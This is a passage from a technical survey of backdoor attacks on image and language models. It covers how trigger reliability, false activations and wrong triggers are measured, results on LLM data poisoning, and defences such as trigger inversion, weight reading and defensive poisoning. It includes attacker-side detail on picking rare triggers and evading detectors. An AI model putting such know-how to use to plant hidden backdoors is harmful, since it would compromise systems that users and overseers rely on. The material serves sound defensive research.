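|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | The trigger | 96.5 |
| Backdoored | None | 0 |
| Backdoored | Stripes shifted by a quarter of their spacing | 19.0 |
| Backdoored | Stripes with a different spacing | 1.0 |
| Backdoored | Horizontal and vertical swapped | 1.5 |
| Clean | The trigger | 0 |

A wrong-trigger rate depends on how closely the wrong trigger resembles the real one, so it is hard to interpret without a description of both. The cross-trigger tests of the Input-Aware attack, for instance, used only patterns made for other images. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a backdoor that makes a language model switch from English to German, using text triggers that look similar to the real one. They report "near-trigger accuracy", the share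 of similar triggers that do not cause the switch, which is 1 minus the wrong-trigger rate.

Part of a trigger can also act as a wrong trigger. In one test in *BackdoorVLM*, researchers trained a model to refuse requests when a text trigger and an image trigger appeared together. The attack success rate (ASR) was 100% with both triggers, 100% with the text alone and 0% with the image alone. The model had learned a broader backdoor than the training data described, which can't be detected by measuring ASR only with both triggers present.

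### Averages and worst cases

If a trigger works 100% of the time indoors, 95% in shade, 90% in sunlight and 15% at dusk, its average success rate is 75% and its worst case is 15%. The average understates the risk from an attacker who can choose the time of day, since that attacker will nearly always succeed, and greatly overstates the risk from one who can only get near the camera at dusk.

Gao and colleagues found an even wider spread. Their network built each scene from two photographs, and they checked whether the object appeared from new viewpoints. It appeared in 97.3% of views when both photographs had the trigger, 84.9% when the stripes in the second were out of line, 56.2% when only the first photograph had the trigger, and 5.2% when only the second did. These figures average 61%. The difference between the two photographs is expected because the attack positions the object relative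 to the first camera.

Failures can follow a pattern even within a single condition. Most of the remaining failures with the full trigger came from photographs taken at widely separated angles, 21 degrees apart on average, compared with 7 degrees for the successes.

The worst-case success rate is also limited, because it covers only the tested conditions, and adding more can lower it but never raise it. *DETOUR* at least averaged over 144 positions spread evenly across the whole picture. Readers can apply their own weights if a paper reports the success rate for each condition.

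### How many photographs are enough

If a trigger works in 18 of 20 photographs, the measured rate $\hat p$ is 90%. The simplest 95% interval, $\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, would run from 77% to an impossible 103%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

For 18 successes in 20, it runs from about 70% to 97%.

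In a comparison on 20 scenes, Gao and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) after blurring of 90% for the full method and 85% for a version trained without degraded images. They credit the extra training with the improvement, but the difference is a single scene. The choice of pattern had a much larger effect. After JPEG compression, the ASR was 85% for the smooth stripes and 10% for a fine checkerboard, a gap much too large to be due to chance. Another data set had only 13 scenes, so the measured ASR of 77% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 92%.

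The true false activation rate may be above zero even when the measured rate is zero, as in the *BEAT* tests. After 200 trigger-free scenes without an activation, the true rate could still be about 1.5%.

Several pictures of the same scene provide less information than the same number of pictures of different scenes. The 97.3% figure comes from 998 views of 200 scenes, or about five views per scene. If failures were independent, the object would appear in all five views for only $0.973^5\approx87\%$ of scenes. It did so for 96.5%, so the failures clustered in a few scenes, and the sample is closer to 200 independent tests than to 998. The same applies to neighbouring video frames.

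Sampling error also makes the worst condition look worse than it is. Suppose a trigger works 90% of the time under each of 20 conditions, and the tester takes 20 photographs under each. There is a 59% chance that at least one condition will score 75% or less. Retesting the worst condition with new photographs would show whether the trigger is actually less reliable there.

### When most activations are accidents

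Because triggers are rare, even a low false activation rate can produce more accidental activations than intended ones. In a hypothetical example, a camera records 10,000 scenes without the trigger and 10 with it. If the false activation rate is 1% and the attack success rate is 80%, the backdoor activates on 100 of the scenes without the trigger and 8 of the scenes with it. About 7% of the 108 activations are therefore intended.

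If a share $\pi$ of all scenes contains the trigger, the intended share of activations is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}.$$

In this example, the false activation rate would have to be 0.08% for half the activations to be intended. Establishing a rate that low would take about 3,700 trigger-free scenes with no activations, far more than most of the tests described so far used.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* measured false activations on 5,000 ordinary queries. One-word triggers activated falsely on 0.8% to 1.2% of the queries, depending on the model, and five-word combinations on 0.1%. At 0.1%, the camera in the example would still produce 10 accidental activations for every 8 intended ones.

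An attacker can estimate before training how often a trigger will appear by chance. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger is a word in a chatbot's own answers. The researchers counted candidate words in three large collections of chatbot conversations and chose "dormant", which was rare in all of them.

### Broad triggers and selective ones

A backdoor that tolerates many changes to its trigger is likely to respond to things that only resemble the trigger. In *GhostSplat*, shifted stripes activated the backdoor in 19% of scenes. This counts as partial robustness if the attacker expects the pattern to shift, but as a wrong-trigger error if only the exact pattern should work, so the tester must decide before the test which variants should activate the backdoor.

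The threshold for success also affects the results, especially the wrong-trigger rate. When Gao and colleagues counted fainter objects too, the ASR rose to 99.0% and the wrong-trigger rate for shifted stripes rose to 31.5%. With a stricter threshold, the figures were 95.5% and 8.0%.

Some attackers want a trigger that works only under specific conditions. The TrojAI programme built triggers that worked only on one class of object, in one part of the picture or in one colour. If a trigger is meant to work in only one place, it is an error if it still works after being moved. To teach models this selectivity, Reese and colleagues also put triggers on images of other classes and kept the correct labels. In text, they found that random words were more specific triggers but easier to notice, while common phrases could activate the backdoor in ordinary use.

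*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) includes a baseline for selectivity. The researchers trained a separate copy of a language model for each candidate trigger phrase, plus one copy that learned the planted behaviour without a trigger. The copy trained without a trigger showed the behaviour on 32% of trigger-free inputs. Copies trained with medical phrases such as "mmHg, pulse" showed it on 28% to 29%, so those phrases hardly confined the behaviour. Phrases that look like formatted instructions worked much better, with the behaviour appearing on 94% to 95% of inputs that contained the phrase and 0% to 18% of those that didn't.

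The paired pictures in *BEAT* showed that selectivity depends on the training data as well as the trigger. In the sunglasses test by Wenger and colleagues, removing the three people in ordinary glasses from the training data also raised the average false activation rate for the 26 other accessories to over 50%.

### A trigger too weak to tell apart

A model may be unable to distinguish a very faint trigger from ordinary inputs. Riaño and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that reaches for a target. The arm succeeded 81% of the time with a clean world model. They then trained backdoored models with different triggers and measured how often the arm succeeded when the trigger was absent. The average success rate was between 74% and 81% for triggers consisting of a red patch, a change in the arm's colour, a blue tint or an added pattern of up to 32 brightness steps out of 255.

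When Riaño and colleagues limited the strength of the added pattern to 8 steps, the attack still controlled 95% of triggered steps, but normal success fell to 45%. The standard deviation between training runs was 39.6 points, so some runs probably stayed close to normal while others almost stopped working. The researchers explain that triggered and clean pictures overlapped at this strength, and that the encoder, which turns each picture into the model's internal state, could not distinguish them. They call this limit a "separability floor".

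The earlier inequality for triggers that resemble ordinary data helps to explain the result. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of pictures without and with the trigger, and let $P_e$ and $Q_e$ be the distributions of the internal states that the encoder computes from them. For a controller that sees only these states,

$$\text{ASR}-\text{false activation rate}\;\le\;\text{TV}(P_e,Q_e)\;\le\;\text{TV}(P,Q).$$

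If the distance between the internal states were 0.5, an attack success rate of 95% would require a false activation rate of at least 45%. The researchers measured task success but not false activations, so general damage to the model may account for some of the loss.

### Why results from different papers are hard to rank

In *TROJANZOO* (2020), Pang, Zhang and colleagues complained that researchers' conclusions were impossible to compare because they tested attacks with different triggers, data sets and networks. A shared protocol solves only part of the problem. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues ran ten attacks on four data sets with common settings. The table gives the ASR in per cent for five of these attacks on ResNet-18. "Low" means that 0.3% of the data were poisoned, or 2% for BppAttack on CIFAR-10. Imagenette is a small collection of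 higher-resolution photographs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 5% poisoned | CIFAR-10, low | Imagenette, 5% poisoned | Imagenette, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 100 | 100 | 86.7 |
| BppAttack | 99.8 | 69.5 | 73.6 | 1.0 |
| Adap-Patch | 30.1 | 92.2 | 20.2 | 0.6 |
| Narcissus | 100 | 98.9 | 86.1 | 13.6 |
| DFST | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.7 |

On CIFAR-10, BppAttack does far better than Adap-Patch at 5% poisoning but much worse at the lower rates. Narcissus, which leaves the labels correct, works almost perfectly on CIFAR-10 at the low rate but mostly fails on Imagenette. Tajalli and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking, partly because the attacks assume different levels of access. DFST, for example, assumes more control over training than BadNets. None of these figures measures robustness to changed conditions, which would add further differences between the attacks.

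The percentage of poisoned data may not be the right basis for comparing attacks. Souly and colleagues trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor in all of them. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Two attacks with the same poisoning rate can therefore use very different numbers of poisoned examples.

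Robustness results depend on the range tested, which may be a shift of a few pixels or a move across the whole picture. Comparisons within one paper, using the same inputs and attacker access, are usually more reliable than comparisons between papers.

Recent benchmarks standardise parts of the test. *BackdoorVLM* compares 12 attacks on two models, mostly with about 1% of the data poisoned. It also tests clean models, inputs without the trigger and inputs with only part of it. Its main experiments do not vary the trigger's position, the lighting or the compression. Tajalli and colleagues' protocol focuses on the traces a backdoor leaves in images, internal features and weights. *BackdoorLLM* (2024) compares the success of attacks on language models, and *ELBA-Bench* (2025) also compares their stealth.

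Abbasi and colleagues list the lack of standard benchmarks across vision tasks as a gap in the field. No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to set a common range of conditions, hold some of them out of training, and require reporting of worst-case success, false activation and wrong-trigger rates for each attack.

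## The family of triggers a model accepts, and what this means for defence

A backdoored model usually responds to more than the one trigger in its training data. Many language models react to fragments of a trigger string, and some image models react to a pattern that has shifted slightly. A defender who finds any one of the accepted triggers may be able to detect the backdoor, but training the model to ignore that one may leave the others working.

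### Many patches from one

Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier using a single 3-by-3-pixel patch. They then searched repeatedly for a patch that would activate it, starting from different random points. The searches produced different patches, which together formed a continuous set. Many of these had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the original patch.

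Another of their models had a checkerboard as its trigger. It also accepted the same checkerboard with black and white swapped, and some patterns between the two. A search that returns only one pattern could find either checkerboard.

This helps explain why an earlier repair method gave erratic results. In that method, the defender recovers one pattern, pastes it onto clean images and retrains the model on them with their correct labels. If the recovered pattern looks very different from the attacker's, the model may learn to ignore the recovered pattern but still respond to the attacker's.

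### Recovering the family with MESA

Qiao and colleagues wanted a generator that covers the whole family of triggers. An ordinary generative network learns from examples, but the defender has no examples of working patches and can only test a proposed patch on the model. Their method, the max-entropy staircase approximator (MESA), learns from these tests alone.

Let $F(p)$ be the average probability that the model gives the target label when patch $p$ is pasted at random places on random test images. For a threshold $\beta$, MESA trains a generator $g$ to minimise

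$$L=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\max(0,\ \beta-F(g(z)))\big]-\alpha\,\hat H(g),$$

where $z$ is random noise and $\hat H$ estimates the entropy of the generated patches, a measure of how spread out they are. The first term is zero for any patch that beats the threshold, so the generator gains nothing by making it stronger. The second term rewards variety, which BaN's loss did not.

Entropy is hard to measure for patches described by 27 numbers (nine pixels in three colours), so MESA uses a second network to estimate how much each patch reveals about the noise that produced it. This quantity equals the entropy if the generator has no other source of randomness. With the weight $\alpha$ set to zero, the generator produced only a few different patches, and at 10 it spread them so widely that many no longer worked. The main experiments used 0.1.

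A single generator treats all patches above its threshold alike, so Qiao and colleagues trained three generators, with thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. A patch with $F(p)=0.85$ belongs to the sets for 0.5 and 0.8 but not the set for 0.9, so counting the sets that contain a patch gives a rough measure of its strength. With $N$ evenly spaced thresholds and perfect generators, this staircase estimate would be within $1/N$ of $F(p)$ for every patch.

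The defender first runs MESA for every label to find the attacker's target. The defender then retrains the model on clean images, pasting a freshly generated patch onto about 1% of them and keeping the correct labels.

The researchers tested this on 51 backdoored models, each with a different black-and-white patch. There are 512 such patches, but only 51 remain after leaving out rotations, mirror images and swaps of black and white. In every model, the generated patches had an average ASR above 94.3% for the true target label and below 5.8% for the other labels.

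Before the repair, the original triggers had ASRs of 92.3% to 99.8%. Retraining on MESA's patches lowered these to between 1.2% and 5.9%, averaging 3.4%. Retraining on a single recovered pattern lowered them to between 2.4% and 51.4%, depending on the trigger and the run. Retraining on the original trigger, which a defender would not normally know, would lower the ASR to 2.4% on average. The repair did not reduce clean accuracy.

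The 5.9% figure comes from the best threshold, 0.9, which the researchers identified by testing the repaired models with the original triggers. A real defender could not run that test and would have to pick a threshold or combine the generators. With the other thresholds or a combination, up to 9.1% of attacks succeeded, which is still much lower than 51.4%. The defender also had to know the size of the patch, and every patch was 3 by 3 pixels.

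In these experiments, Qiao and colleagues tested each repair only with the original patch and did not search the repaired models for other patches that still worked.

### Inputs that follow the trigger's direction

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, searched repaired models for other inputs that gave the attacker's label. They began with the effect of the original trigger inside the network. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the features of image $x$, the 512 numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. The trigger shifts these features, on average, in the direction

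$$d=\frac{\mathbb{E}_x[\varphi(T(x))]-\mathbb{E}_x[\varphi(x)]}{\big\|\mathbb{E}_x[\varphi(T(x))]-\mathbb{E}_x[\varphi(x)]\big\|}.$$

To test whether this direction matters, the researchers took 100 clean CIFAR-10 images and moved their features along $d$ without changing the images. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the full shift, and to nearly 100% at the full shift.

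They then searched for small changes to each image that would have a similar effect. For a clean image $x$, the search looks for an altered image $x'$ that maximises

$$J(x')=-\ell(f_w(x'),t)+\lambda\,\langle\varphi(x'),d\rangle,\qquad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

The first term favours the target label, and the second favours features that point along $d$. The limit $\epsilon$ applies to every pixel. Abad and colleagues call the results "alternative triggers", although each one is computed for a single image and a single model.

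They report that alternative triggers still succeeded more than 90% of the time after defences had reduced the original trigger to the level of guessing. Their tables give lower figures for two of the defences, BAN and NAD. BAN fine-tunes the model while disturbing its internal units, and NAD fine-tunes it to imitate a clean model's internal attention. The table shows success rates in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give about 10%.

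| Backdoor | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Faint overlay | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| WaNet | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Input-Aware | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

The third defence was retraining on the original trigger with correct labels. This cut the original trigger's success rate to near chance for every backdoor except Input-Aware, but alternative triggers often stayed highly effective. Retraining on the alternative triggers also helped little. On CIFAR-10, a new search still succeeded at least 95% of the time for every backdoor except Input-Aware.

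### Backdoors and ordinary weaknesses

Abad and colleagues conclude that the backdoor survives these repairs. However, their search closely resembles the usual search for adversarial examples, which also succeeds on models without a backdoor. The alternative triggers could therefore be exploiting a weakness that the attacker did not create.

The researchers' comparison points to this possibility. They ran projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard adversarial search, towards the target label without using $d$. With the largest pixel limit on ResNet-18, PGD matched or slightly beat the guided search in all 12 combinations of data set and backdoor. For BadNets on Tiny ImageNet, for example, PGD succeeded on 93.2% of images and the guided search on 89.5%.

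Alternative triggers shift the features along $d$, but this is weak evidence that they use the backdoor. In the final layer, the score for each label is a weighted sum of the features. Abad and colleagues found that moving along $d$ raises the target label's score a lot and the others only a little. An input needs a high score for the target label to be classified as that label, so its features will tend to point along $d$ whether or not it uses the backdoor. The features of inputs found by PGD also followed $d$, though less closely than those of inputs from the guided search.

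In another test, untargeted PGD, which changes the input to produce any wrong label, gave the target label among its least common results. This test therefore gave no sign that the backdoor had made the target label easy to reach.

Abad and colleagues tested the original triggers on clean models and got success rates close to guessing, which confirms that those triggers depend on the backdoor. But they did not run either search on a clean model. If PGD produced the target label as often on a clean model as on a repaired one, its success after a repair would not show that a backdoor remained. The fairest comparison would also apply the same repairs to the clean models.

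A search can find patterns that act like triggers even in a clean model. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues searched a clean CIFAR-10 classifier for patterns that make it classify images of one class as another. Across all 90 ordered pairs of classes, the patterns worked on 78% of new images on average, and each changed at most 75 of the 1,024 pixels. On eight pairs of ImageNet classes, patterns covering less than 2% of the picture worked on 62% of images.

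Unlike alternative triggers, these patterns change a few pixels by large amounts and work on many images of the same class. They still show that finding a pattern with a high success rate is not enough to identify a backdoor.

MESA gives stronger evidence on this point because the other labels act as a control. The same search, limited to 3-by-3 patches, found almost no patches that worked for them. In that small space of possible triggers, the family of working patches seems to come from the backdoor.

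*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) also reports that the original backdoor still exists in defended models and can be reactivated. A low ASR for the original trigger is therefore not enough to show that a repair has worked. A convincing test would also search for other triggers and compare the results with those for a clean model.

### How a trigger's size and direction matter

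*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) works out which triggers are easiest for a model to learn. It analyses a classifier with two labels and an attacker who only supplies data. The attacker adds the same vector $\eta$ to a share $\rho$ of the inputs and gives them the target label. The attack counts as successful if, as training data increases, the errors on clean and triggered inputs both shrink as fast as a clean model's error would.

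Let $q(\eta)$ be the chance that a clean input lies at least $\|\eta\|/4$ from the average of its class, measured along the trigger's direction, taking the larger of the two classes' values. If the trigger is large enough compared with the gap between the classes in that direction, the errors satisfy

$$r_{\text{clean}}\le\frac{r_{\text{mix}}}{1-\rho}+C\left(\frac{q(\eta)}{1-\rho}\right)^{a},\qquad
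r_{\text{triggered}}\le\frac{r_{\text{mix}}}{\rho}+C\left(\frac{q(\eta)}{\rho}\right)^{a}.$$

Here $r_{\text{mix}}$ is the error on the poisoned mixture, and $C$ and $a$ are constants that depend on how error is measured. More training data usually reduces $r_{\text{mix}}$ but does not change $q(\eta)$, which depends only on the trigger and the clean data. A small $\rho$ weakens the bound for triggered inputs, and a large $\rho$ weakens the bound for clean inputs.

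A larger trigger makes $q(\eta)$ smaller, because fewer clean inputs lie that far out. For a trigger of fixed size, the best direction is the one in which clean data vary least. If the data in each class follow a normal distribution, the required trigger size grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n}$ for $n$ training examples. Going from a thousand examples to a million would raise it by only about 41%.

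If clean data do not vary in some direction, a trigger of any size can work there. In the BadNets experiment, for example, the bottom right corner of the handwritten digit images was always dark. Wang and colleagues use the same result to explain why changes too small to see can work as triggers in photographs.

The experiments broadly agree with the theory. In a simulation with two classes, the error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger pointed in the direction of least variation. On CIFAR-10, raising the pixel values of a corner patch from 15 to 30 (out of 255) increased the attack's success rate from 87% to 99%.

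The theory may also explain why some accepted patches are stronger than the original. A larger shift in the same direction moves the input further from clean data, so a model that has learned the smaller shift may respond even more reliably to the larger one. This would fit the finding by Turner and colleagues that making a faint trigger stronger did not make it less effective. However, the theory covers only one constant trigger and does not predict how a network will respond to others.

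### Four defences and their assumptions

Many defences rely on a specific property of the trigger. For example, flipping or shrinking the image, as in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, stops the attack if the trigger fails when moved. Four other well-known defences make different assumptions.

Neural Cleanse assumes that one small pattern activates the backdoor on any image. For each label $t$, it searches for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that minimise

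$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell\big(f_w((1-m)\otimes x+m\otimes p),\,t\big)\big]+\lambda\|m\|_1.$$

The first term makes the pattern produce the label, and the second keeps the mask small. Every label has some pattern that produces it, but the pattern for a backdoor's target should be unusually small. Neural Cleanse compares the sizes of these patterns across labels to compute an anomaly score, and a score above 2 indicates a backdoor.

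STRIP, which blends each input with clean images, assumes that a trigger stays visible in the blends and keeps producing the same label.

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for poisoned examples in the training data. Both assume that the trigger makes the model's internal features for poisoned images differ from those for clean images. Activation Clustering groups images by their features, so the poisoned ones should form a separate group. Spectral Signatures looks for outliers along the directions in which the features vary most.

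Wenger and colleagues tested all four defences on their face recognition models, using physical triggers other than the earrings. Salem and colleagues tested the first two on backdoors with changing patches.

| Defence | Physical objects | Changing patches |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detected 0–60% of models, depending on the object | Detected none |
| STRIP | Detected 11–41% of triggered photographs | Failed for some target labels |
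| Activation Clustering | Found 41–54% of poisoned photographs | Not tested |
| Spectral Signatures | Found 41–45% of poisoned photographs | Not tested |

Neural Cleanse detected 60% of the models backdoored with dot stickers, 30% of those with white tape, 10% of those with sunglasses, and none of those with a bandana or a tattoo. It may have missed the bandana because it searches for small patterns and the bandana is large, but that wouldn't explain why it missed the tattoos, which were small.

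STRIP missed most triggers when Wenger and colleagues set it to raise false alarms on 5% of clean inputs. It did poorly because blending the photographs made the real objects used as triggers fade.

Wenger and colleagues report that Activation Clustering had a false positive rate of 58% to 74%. If that is the share of clean photographs it flagged, it did worse than chance, because it was more likely to flag clean photographs than poisoned ones. The internal features of clean and triggered photographs were strongly correlated, possibly because the network already had features for everyday objects such as sunglasses.

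Spectral Signatures flagged nearly half the poisoned photographs. When the researchers deleted the flagged photographs and retrained the model from scratch, the ASR fell by less than two percentage points. A quarter of the training data had been poisoned, so enough poisoned photographs remained to keep the backdoor working.

Salem and colleagues say Neural Cleanse failed on their models because the triggers varied in place and appearance, and because every label was a backdoor target, so none stood out from the rest. The tests do not separate these causes, so they do not show how well Neural Cleanse would detect changing patches that all target a single label. The STRIP result comes from a version of c-BaN that the researchers had adapted to make detection harder.

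Februus finds the most influential part of an image, removes it and fills the gap. In tests, it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of a fixed trigger to 0.25%, but the ASRs of Random Backdoor, BaN and c-BaN fell only to 80.5%, 81.7% and 72%. An autoencoder that reconstructed each image before classification was effective on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the ASR of c-BaN by only about 25 percentage points, and it also lowered clean accuracy by almost five.

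MNTD did much better. It trains a detector on examples of clean and backdoored models, without assuming that the trigger is small or fixed. Of the 50 such detectors Salem and colleagues trained, 49 flagged the Random Backdoor model, 37 flagged BaN and 49 flagged c-BaN. Only one flagged a version of c-BaN designed to evade this kind of detector.

### Better trigger inversion

Neural Cleanse can fail either because its assumption is wrong or because its search stops too early. The search has to adjust the mask and the pattern together, and it often settles on many faint changes. In one test on a clean CIFAR-10 model, it found a pattern that changed 725 pixels and worked on 66% of images. The improved search by Tao and colleagues found one that changed 39 pixels and worked on 83%.

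The method uses no mask and gives each pixel two variables, one for making it brighter and one for making it darker. The search minimises the total change, using an S-shaped function to turn each variable into a penalty. Because the function is nearly flat at both ends, the search tends to leave a pixel almost unchanged or change it a lot.

WaNet bends each image slightly instead of adding a patch. On published WaNet models for four data sets, Neural Cleanse gave anomaly scores between 1.03 and 1.74 and missed them all, while the new method gave scores between 2.25 and 3.15 and detected them all. The researchers think the models had learned to react to simple features such as curly lines, which a small pattern can imitate.

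The WaNet result also supports the idea that a model accepts a family of triggers. The models responded to patterns that the attackers had never used, and these patterns were unusually small compared with those for other labels. This comparison within the same model provides some of the control missing from the experiments by Abad and colleagues.

Tao and colleagues also added their search to an existing scanner and tested the combination on 300 clean and backdoored models from the TrojAI programme. This raised the scanner's accuracy, already close to 90%, by two percentage points. The method needs some clean images, and patterns that occur naturally in clean models can still cause false alarms.

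### Reading a trigger from the weights

Trigger inversion requires running a suspect model many times. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, avoids this for language models by examining how fine-tuning changed the weights. The defender needs the original model and a few clean fine-tuned versions of it, but no poisoned examples.

The method looks for a token that the changed weights process unusually. $\Delta W$ is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a clean fine-tuned model at one place in the network. $v_k$ is the vector that token $k$ produces there in the original model, averaged over five neutral sentence openings. The size of $\Delta W v_k$ measures how much the change affects that token.

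Some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning, however. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score $s_k$ with its mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ among clean models:

$$z_k=\frac{s_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

The method calculates this at several places in the early layers, keeps each token's highest value and reports the top-ranked word or word fragment.

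Khilar's backdoors made a model agree with a user's wrong answer when the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". For that phrase, the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the correct phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The backdoors used six phrases, each in two or three training runs.

The training data also included decoy phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", which shared a word with the trigger but did not change the model's answer. So the method did more than find an unusual opening phrase.

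The result is strong for this type of trigger, but all the models had at most half a billion parameters and learned the same artificial task. The method also finds a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind it, since restoring all the examined weights to their original values still left an attack success rate of 97%. Attackers who know the method can defeat it, in some cases without weakening the backdoor. Khilar notes that close variants of the phrase may also work, so the trigger identified by the recovered token may not be the only one.

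### Merging the attacker's trigger with the defender's

A defender who controls training can try to remove a backdoor without identifying its trigger. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) does this by adding harmless backdoors. It uses four triggers, such as "mn", inserting each into 1% of the training examples and pairing it with a fixed string of unrelated words. The model learns these backdoors at the same time as the attacker's.

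The second stage teaches the model to ignore the defender's triggers. It uses 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand. For a prompt $x$ with correct answer $y$, let $x_d$ be the prompt with a defensive trigger and $y_d$ its unrelated words. The loss is

$$L=\ell(y\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d\mid x_d)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer. The first term preserves ordinary performance, and the second makes the correct answer more likely than the unrelated words when the trigger is present.

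This also weakens the attacker's backdoor if the model handles both kinds of trigger similarly. Kim and Lee tested for this similarity by comparing how the triggers shifted the internal state of Llama 2 7B. They found the two main directions of the shifts from each kind of trigger. On average, 25% to 37% of one kind of shift lay in the other's main directions, depending on the attacker's behaviour. For random directions, the overlap was at most about 0.1%.

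They tested the defence on Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B, with backdoors that made the models rude or made them refuse requests. The triggers were a rare string, an inserted sentence, a particular grammatical structure or the writing style of GPT-4o. The attacks' success rates ranged from 36% to 96% before the defence was applied, and none was above 3.7% afterwards.

The defence made the models somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. Qwen3 8B followed 90.4% of clean instructions correctly after training on clean data, and between 76.6% and 88.9% after training on poisoned data with the defence. A varied trigger was not always harder to remove. On Llama 2 with the rude behaviour, fine-tuning on clean examples lowered the style trigger's success rate from 83.5% to 1.8%, but the grammatical trigger's only from 96.3% to 94.5%.

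The number of defensive triggers also matters. On a smaller Qwen model, four triggers reduced the success rate of every attack to 0.5% or less, but with six the attacks succeeded 39% to 97% of the time. Kim and Lee suggest that too many triggers teach the model to respond unusually to anything odd in a prompt. If so, the defence would enlarge the family of triggers the model accepts.

### Tests on varied and semantic triggers

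The newer defences have faced very different kinds of trigger, as the table shows.

| Defence | Varied triggers | Semantic triggers |
|---|---|---|
| MESA | Patches at random places, with one appearance per model | None |
| Inversion by Tao and colleagues | Polygons at random places, WaNet and another image-dependent trigger | None |
| Weight reading by Khilar | None | None |
| Defensive poisoning by Kim and Lee | Grammatical structure and writing style | One meaningful trigger that could occur in ordinary prompts |

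Kim and Lee report that the defence had a similar effect on the meaningful trigger, but they leave richer triggers and models with several attackers' backdoors to future research. None of the main experiments used a whole topic as the trigger, as Yan and colleagues did, or a relation between objects, like the person under an umbrella. Such triggers have no single string or patch for a defender to recover. A method that reads weights might find a word related to the topic, but the defender would still have to work out which other prompts activate the backdoor.

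## How trigger generators relate to generators of adversarial examples

A trigger generator and a generator of adversarial examples can be almost identical. BaN turns random numbers into patches that make a classifier give a chosen label. Some generators that attack models without backdoors do the same. They differ in whether the attacker also changes the classifier.

### One objective with two sets of weights

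Let $T_\theta(x,z)$ be image $x$ with a pattern added by a generator with weights $\theta$. The generator may read the image, random noise $z$, or both. As before, $f_w$ is the classifier, $t$ the attacker's label and $c$ a random change such as a shift or a new camera angle. One objective covers both kinds of attack:

$$J(w,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_w(x),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,z,c}\big[\ell\big(f_w(c(T_\theta(x,z))),\,t\big)\big].$$

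These are the clean and backdoor terms of the earlier training objective, with a generator supplying the pattern. If the attacker wants a single pattern, $\theta$ can be its pixel values.

If the attacker freezes $w$ at the weights of an honestly trained model, the clean term is constant and training can only adjust the pattern, which produces an adversarial example. If the attacker instead freezes $\theta$, the trigger stays the same while the classifier learns to respond to it, which is ordinary poisoning, as in BadNets. Training both $w$ and $\theta$ produces a learned backdoor such as BaN or LIRA.

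With perfect optimisation, training both can never give a worse result than training one. For any starting weights $w_0$ and $\theta_0$,

$$\min_{w,\theta}J(w,\theta)\;\le\;\min\Big\{\min_\theta J(w_0,\theta),\ \min_w J(w,\theta_0)\Big\},$$

because the attacker could always leave one set unchanged. This helps explain why backdoors can use much weaker patterns. LIRA had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% with changes of about one brightness step out of 255. A comparable generator in Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked a frozen ImageNet classifier and got the chosen label for 89.1% of images, with changes of up to 10 steps. The comparison is rough, because the data sets and networks differ.

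### One perturbation for many images

The adversarial methods below date mostly from 2016 to 2018 and attack the image classifiers of that time. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm for finding a single faint pattern that changes a classifier's answer on most images. The algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of images. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that would, adds it, and scales the total back to the permitted size. It repeats this until the pattern works on enough images.

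The researchers computed patterns from 10,000 ImageNet images and tested them on 50,000 others. With changes limited to 10 brightness steps, the patterns changed the label of 77.8% to 93.7% of images across six networks. Any change of label counted as success, which is much easier to achieve than a label chosen in advance. For one network, a pattern computed from only 500 images worked on more than 30% of new ones.

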